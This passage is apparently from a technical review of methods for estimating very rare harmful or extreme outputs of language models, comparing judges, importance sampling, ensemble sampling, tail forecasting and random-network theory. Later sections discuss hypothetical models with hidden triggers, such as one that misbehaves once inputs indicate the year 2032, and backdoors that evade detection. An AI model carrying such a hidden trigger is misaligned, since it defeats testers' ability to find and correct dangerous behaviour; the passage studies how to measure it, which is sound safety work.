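At a true rate of $10^{-6}$, a run of 100 million responses would give about 10,100 hits. The estimate would be 101 times too high, even though its standard error would be only 1%. Missed hits cause a smaller error, since a judge that misses a fifth of the harmful responses makes the reference 20% too low, however rare the behaviour is.

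Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but they report neither a false-positive rate nor a hand check of the hits. Yang and colleagues list reliance on such judges as a weakness of earlier references. If the judge wrongly flagged the same share of responses to every request, that share could be at most about 2 in 100,000 for Olmo-3-7B, because so few requests got any hits. Even that rate would be enough to produce all of Olmo's hits on requests that got only one. But the mistakes may well be concentrated on a few requests, and the limit may not hold for other models.

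Comparing the estimator with the reference does not reveal these mistakes, because both use the same judge. Importance sampling with this judge estimates $m$, and its estimate can agree perfectly with the reference even when the reference is far from $q$.

The shared judge can even make a good estimate look bad. Suppose most false hits are refusals that the judge misreads. The steered copy seldom refuses, so 1,000 of its responses will rarely include such a refusal. Most estimates will therefore leave out these false hits and be closer to the true rate than the reference is, but they will appear too low in the plot.

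Reading the hits by hand removes the false ones, and it takes little work when hits are rare. With 10,000 responses per request and a false-positive rate of $10^{-4}$, there would be about 313 false hits per model, which one person could read in a few days. For an importance sampling estimate, that person should start with the hits that have the largest weights, because they contribute most to the result.

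Reading the hits takes much more work when the behaviour is rarer. To measure a rate of $10^{-6}$ to within 10%, researchers need about 100 real hits, which would be mixed in with 10,000 false ones. Reading a random tenth of the hits would find only about ten real ones, raising the error back to 32%. Reading hits also does not reveal harmful responses that the judge missed. Finding those would require reading responses it did not flag, and those with a score of 0.5 are the obvious place to start.

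Readers also need a definition they can apply consistently. The instructions to the judge describe the middle grades as partial help that may be vague or incorrect, and a score of 0.75 presumably corresponds to the highest of these. In the sycophancy test, one response counted as a hit although some readers would call it ordinary politeness. It begins "Many people share your opinion" and then discusses the drawbacks of nine-to-five work.

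### Other references for whole responses

Three other projects measure rare properties of whole responses and compare at least some of their estimates with direct sampling. Dorman and colleagues study stories that are unusually hard to read or have an extreme probability. Liu and colleagues study toxic stories and harmful answers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, study responses that run for thousands of tokens or repeat themselves almost endlessly.

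| Source | Event | Size of reference run | Rarest value checked in the main text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorman and colleagues | Extreme readability score or log-probability | 4.2 million responses | At best $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, which is one hit | Smaller error bars than direct sampling in the tails, but no independent values further out |
| Liu and colleagues | Classifier rates a story as highly toxic | 1,048,576 responses | $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, 13 hits | Best average 1.0% from a reference with a 28% error |
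| Liu and colleagues | Judge rates an answer as harmful | 10,000 responses | $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$, 25 hits | Average 26% from a reference with a 20% error |
| Eshra and colleagues | At least 20,000 tokens, or near-total repetition | Not stated | Not stated | Average of five runs inside the 95% interval of direct sampling in all four cases |

**Continuous scores.** Dorman and colleagues avoid judge error by using scores that a program can calculate exactly. Their readability index rises with characters per word and words per sentence. The model, TinyStories-8M, writes children's stories, so a high score is a simple stand-in for unwanted behaviour. Some of the highest-scoring texts are mostly the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times.

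Their random walk samples responses $x$ from

$$p_\lambda(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-\lambda \phi(x)}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the walk favours high or low scores. They increase the strength in ten steps, with 40,000 moves at each, and then combine all the samples with a standard reweighting method from chemistry. The method needs a score that changes gradually. Dorman and colleagues warn that favouring a yes-or-no event directly does not work, because the walk gets no signal until it reaches the event.

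Yang and colleagues object that the deep tails remain unverified, since the only independent values come from direct sampling. In 4.2 million responses, an event needs a probability of about $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to have 100 expected hits. Dorman and colleagues examine the error further into the tails. They resample whole walks to get 96% intervals, discard settings at which the walks give inconsistent results, and test how much the results change when the walks are twice as long. In parts of the tail the change is almost as large as the estimate, so they conclude that the values there are probably of the right order of magnitude.

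These checks can show that the walks are too short, but all the walks make the same kind of move, so they could all miss the same responses, as they did in Yang and colleagues' test on rare tokens. When Dorman and colleagues compare the two methods' relative errors, they use their own estimate as the best guess of the true value wherever direct sampling found nothing, so the comparison cannot show whether their estimate is right in those cases.

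**Weighted ensemble sampling.** Liu and colleagues' method draws every token from the original model but gives more attention to promising beginnings:

1. Start many responses with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. Let the model extend each one by a few tokens.
3. Group the partial responses by how likely they seem to reach the event.
4. Copy responses in small groups and drop some in large ones, until all groups are about the same size. Share each group's total weight equally among its members.
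5. Repeat from the second step until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of the hits.

For example, if 98 of 100 partial stories are harmless and 2 are violent, the program continues with 50 of each, and each violent story now has a weight of 0.0004 instead of 0.01. Regrouping leaves each group's expected contribution unchanged, so the estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, but poor groups make it noisier. With random groups, 91% of the runs on the toxic-story prompt returned zero. The better versions group partial stories by the model's internal values early on and by the toxicity score later.

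On that prompt, the most efficient version needed about half as many responses as counting to reach the same accuracy. The spread across runs suggests that both rival methods, Twisted SMC and the steered model from Angell and colleagues, were less efficient than counting.

For the harmful answers, Liu and colleagues gave each method 1,024 responses per run and averaged five runs on each of three requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The steered model's averages differed from the references by 31%, 44% and 129%. The references have standard errors of 6%, 5% and 20%, so their noise doesn't explain these differences. But this may not be a fair test of the steered model, because on the first request the steering had not made harmful answers more common. The steered model produced them 2.3% of the time and the original model 2.6%. Weighted ensemble sampling came closer to the references, with differences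 of 14%, 16% and 26%. On the first two requests, though, its results varied between runs at least as much as a plain count of 1,024 responses would.

The clearest result comes from a test in which Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold that defined the event for another story prompt and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the reference probability is based on about 303 hits and has a standard error of 6%. The estimates from twisted SMC and the steered model were 61% and 58% too low, while those from the four versions of weighted ensemble sampling were off by 1% to 14%. Samplers aimed at the original event had produced too few of the milder cases that now counted.

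**Black-box tails.** Eshra and colleagues need only the text of a model's responses, so they can test commercial models. They generate random 40-token prompts from a fixed formula based on a small model's vocabulary. They use argmax decoding for the open-weight models, so the randomness comes from the prompts, as in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The method starts with 1,000 prompts and, like GA-AMLS, raises the threshold in steps, keeping the most severe tenth and multiplying the estimate by 0.1 each time. The lowest estimate for a commercial model is $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$, the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort writes at least 6,000 tokens.

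Both events have exact definitions, so there is no judge to make mistakes, but the probabilities depend heavily on the artificial prompts. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the chance of a 20,000-token response is 55% with prompts based on its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts based on Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues intend their values for comparing models under the same conditions, not for forecasting how often users will see such responses. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked against direct sampling.

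One of their sensitivity tests shows how the estimate can go wrong outside that range. With a simpler prompt formula for Qwen3-14B, the length threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two consecutive steps because many responses had the same length. A step that leaves the threshold unchanged still multiplies the estimate by 0.1, which can make the result up to ten times too low. Eshra and colleagues give no probability for this case and acknowledge that their program does not correct for such ties.

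## Events too rare for any reference

An estimate of $10^{-15}$ is practically impossible to check by counting. Five hits, the fewest Wu and Hilton's benchmark accepts, would take about $5 \times 10^{15}$ samples. By the earlier estimate, one accelerator would need about 1,400 years to draw them, even from the 4-layer model with hex inputs. At 2.5 billion uses a day, such an event would occur about once in 1,100 years, so it matters mainly because a change in the inputs could make it common. Accurate estimates down to $10^{-9}$ are only weak evidence that a method would work at $10^{-15}$.

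### Triggers that no search can find

Random inputs have triggered every target in a brute-force benchmark, so inputs that trigger these targets exist and are not too hard to find. Importance sampling depends on finding such inputs. Wu and Hilton point out that this search is at least as hard as the one in adversarial training, where developers look for inputs that provoke a failure and then train the model on them. When the search fails, the estimate is usually zero. Importance sampling outperforms activation extrapolation on the benchmark, but it may not do so on targets for which every search would fail, because the benchmark contains none.

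Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash function scrambles any input into a fixed number of bits, here 256. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a particular hash. Changing one character of the input changes about half of the bits, so finding an input whose hash is close to the target doesn't help find one that matches it. But the probability of a particular hash is easy to estimate. Treating each bit as a fair coin flip gives $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. If there are fewer than $2^{256}$ possible inputs, many hashes never occur and their exact probability is zero, but nobody can tell which ones, so $2^{-256}$ is still the best estimate.

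A benchmark could include an easier version of this problem. A hash starts with 28 zero bits with probability $2^{-28}$, or $3.7 \times 10^{-9}$, which gives about 16 hits in $2^{32}$ samples. An importance sampler that takes 65,536 draws, with nothing to guide it toward hits, would find one in only about one of every 4,000 runs. This would test whether a method can estimate the probability without searching for hits, on an event that researchers can still measure by brute-force sampling.

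ARC sees activation extrapolation as a way to handle triggers that are too hard to find, but the existing methods would not solve the hash problem either. At the benchmark's budget, QLD estimates a probability as a fraction of $2^{32}$ artificial combinations, so its smallest estimate above zero is $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$. To reach $10^{-15}$, it would need at least 32 million forward passes, and its independence assumption would still have to hold at probabilities that small.

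Hilton's example of a model that behaves differently once its inputs indicate the year 2032 is closer to the failures people worry about. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit. Hilton hopes a method that examines the model's internals could find the dangerous behavior without triggering it. He imagines three neurons that each check one detail, such as the president's name, and a failure that occurs only when all three are active.

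Suppose testers randomise these details, and each of the three neurons is active on one input in 100,000. Ordinary sampling can measure these rates, and multiplying them gives $10^{-15}$. This is correct only if the neurons are independent. If they are always active together, the probability is $10^{-5}$, which is ten billion times higher. If no input activates all three, it is zero. A run of 4.3 billion samples would show whether the neurons are always active together, but could not distinguish $10^{-15}$ from zero.

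Wu and Hilton note that a test with such a wide range of inputs also needs a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could never meet it by accident. Otherwise, harmless accidents could account for most of the estimate.

### Forecasting from a small sample to a larger one

One way to test extrapolation is to forecast from a small sample and compare the forecast with a larger one. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries from a much smaller number $m$. They first convert each query's elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

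$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

According to extreme value theory, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score above $\psi$ satisfies

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

when $\psi$ is high. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the small sample. Setting $S = 1/n$ then gives the score that about one query in $n$ exceeds:

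$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved from $-8$ to $-4$, and on a straight line it halves again with every further factor of ten, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for one query in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for one in 100,000. The sample doesn't need to contain a failure, because every query has a measurable probability of causing one.

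In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four models, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions, which takes a single forward pass per query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal-distribution method.

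Forecasts were much closer in a test on whole responses. Jones and colleagues drew 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that indicates useful instructions. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 orders of magnitude for reporting the highest probability in the small sample. Part of the reason may be that these probabilities were higher, because an error in the fitted slope then changes the forecast by fewer orders of magnitude. A slope fitted to ten points can easily be off by 30%. In the example above, that would change the forecast for one query in 100,000 from 10% to between 3% and 22%. If the probability for one query in 1,000 were $10^{-40}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the same error would give a forecast between $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-7}$.

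Using so few points is typical of the approach. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that such estimators use only the small part of a sample relevant to the tail.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their large samples are at most three orders of magnitude larger than their small ones. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000 queries, but the largest sets were drawn repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which would take only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice as far as they tested. Angell and colleagues ran a weaker check on 7,725 queries (309 requests in 25 wordings each). They forecast from 30% of the queries to the other 70%, a set only 2.3 times as large.

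The forecast can fail even when it extrapolates only a short way. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured risk as the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, their forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

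Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three causes. The first is noise in the highest scores, which tends to inflate forecasts made from ten points. This may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The second is that the true tail may curve away from the straight line in either direction. The third is a rare kind of input that appears in the larger sample but not in the smaller one. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts contains no such attack about 87% of the time, while a sample of 891 usually contains at least one.

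Better statistics can't solve this last problem. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs are barely related to its scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on common inputs can predict the rare scores. They instead fine-tune the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast. In an experiment where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But the training needs large samples that include the rare inputs, and they tested the fine-tuned model only on the kinds of tasks it was trained on. Neither the forecast nor the fine-tuning would account for a trigger that is missing from both samples, such as the year 2032.

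### Random networks that theory can describe

Another way to gain confidence is to study networks simple enough to prove how accurate an estimator is. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Hilton is a coauthor, and the first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the benchmark. An MLP repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix and applies a simple function to each result, here usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, and the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network.

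Their method, cumulant propagation, runs no inputs through the network. It tracks a summary of how the numbers in each layer are distributed:

1. Start with the known distribution of the inputs.
2. At each matrix, calculate how the means, the covariances and some higher-order terms change. These quantities are called cumulants, and those of third and higher order measure how far a distribution is from normal.
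3. At each simple function, approximate the new cumulants with a series and drop the smallest terms.
4. At the last layer, report the mean.

This works because each number in a wide random network is a weighted sum of many others, so its distribution is close to normal and a few cumulants describe it well. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

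The theory bounds the error but doesn't give the true value. Wu and colleagues still got their references by brute force, using $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) samples. The proof also covers only the average over random weights as the width grows, and it assumes that the simple functions are polynomials.

To create rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers, and gave sampling the same amount of computation as their method, which allowed 5,695 samples. An event needs a probability of about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to occur once on average in that many samples. At probabilities 100 times lower than this, their method's relative error was still below 30%. It beat every alternative down to a probability of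 about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, which is nearly 10,000 times lower than $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. Below that, no method did much better than always guessing zero.

Noise in the references does not explain this failure, because at a probability of $2 \times 10^{-8}$, $2^{34}$ samples still give more than 300 hits and a standard error of about 6%. The proof does not rule out the failure because it limits only the absolute error. An error of one in a million is tiny for an ordinary average but is 100 times a probability of $10^{-8}$. The theorem also does not apply to the function that creates the rare events, which is not a polynomial, so the good results at higher probabilities are only experimental evidence.

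Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, because training gives the weights structure. They suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part, and they expect that finding the structure will require information about how training proceeded.

### Whether the error follows a trend

Researchers can also check whether an estimator's error changes steadily as events become rarer. If it does, they have some basis for extending the trend beyond the reference range. In Parulekar and Liu's results, QLD's overestimation grows quite regularly as targets become rarer. For each range of hit counts, the table gives the overestimate that would produce the average loss at $\alpha = 1.5$, and uses the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale as the typical probability.

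| Typical reference probability | QLD overestimate, 1 layer | QLD overestimate, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 80 times | 50 times |
| $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 360 times | 340 times |
| $2.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1,500 times | 600 times |
| $7.4 \times 10^{-9}$ | 2,500 times | 1,400 times |
| $2.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | 5,100 times | 2,400 times |

On the 1-layer model, QLD's overestimate grows about fourfold each time the probability falls tenfold. A straight line on a log-log plot through the two most common groups predicts an overestimate of about 3,700 times for the rarest group, close to the actual 5,100, so the trend holds for almost two orders of magnitude beyond the data used to fit it. A line through the most common and the rarest groups, extended to a probability of $10^{-15}$, gives an overestimate of about 40 million times, so QLD's estimate would be about $4 \times 10^{-8}$.

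A user could divide by this factor, but the correction would apply only on average, because QLD's errors vary widely between tokens. The other methods offer less basis for extrapolation, because the zeros from importance sampling don't indicate how small a probability is, and GA-AMLS's average loss on the 1-layer model shows no clear trend.

The bigger uncertainty is whether rarer events happen in the same way as more common ones. There is good reason to expect this for the hash, because each additional zero halves the probability, whether researchers count outputs with 10 zeros or calculate the chance of 100. There is no such reason for a model with a hidden branch for the year 2032, since its ordinary outputs could follow the trend perfectly and still provide no information about the branch.

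### From small models to real systems

Wu and Hilton's benchmark covers only models with one to four layers, independent input tokens and single-token events. Wu and Hilton hope others will extend it to longer outputs and more natural inputs. ARC notes that QLD and GLD would work unchanged with such inputs.

When someone in the audience objected that real threats are complex and interactive, Hilton agreed that a useful method would have to handle long generated responses and perhaps calls to other programs, which he said "sounds kind of scarily ambitious". He also said that ARC had not shown that methods based on a model's internals can match sampling in realistic transformers. Such a method has to find and use a great deal of structure in a trained model, which is why the team went back to random networks. Hilton expects that, even in theory, the method will have to be given some of this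 structure. His example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, because there may be no efficient way to tell from the model alone whether it contains one.
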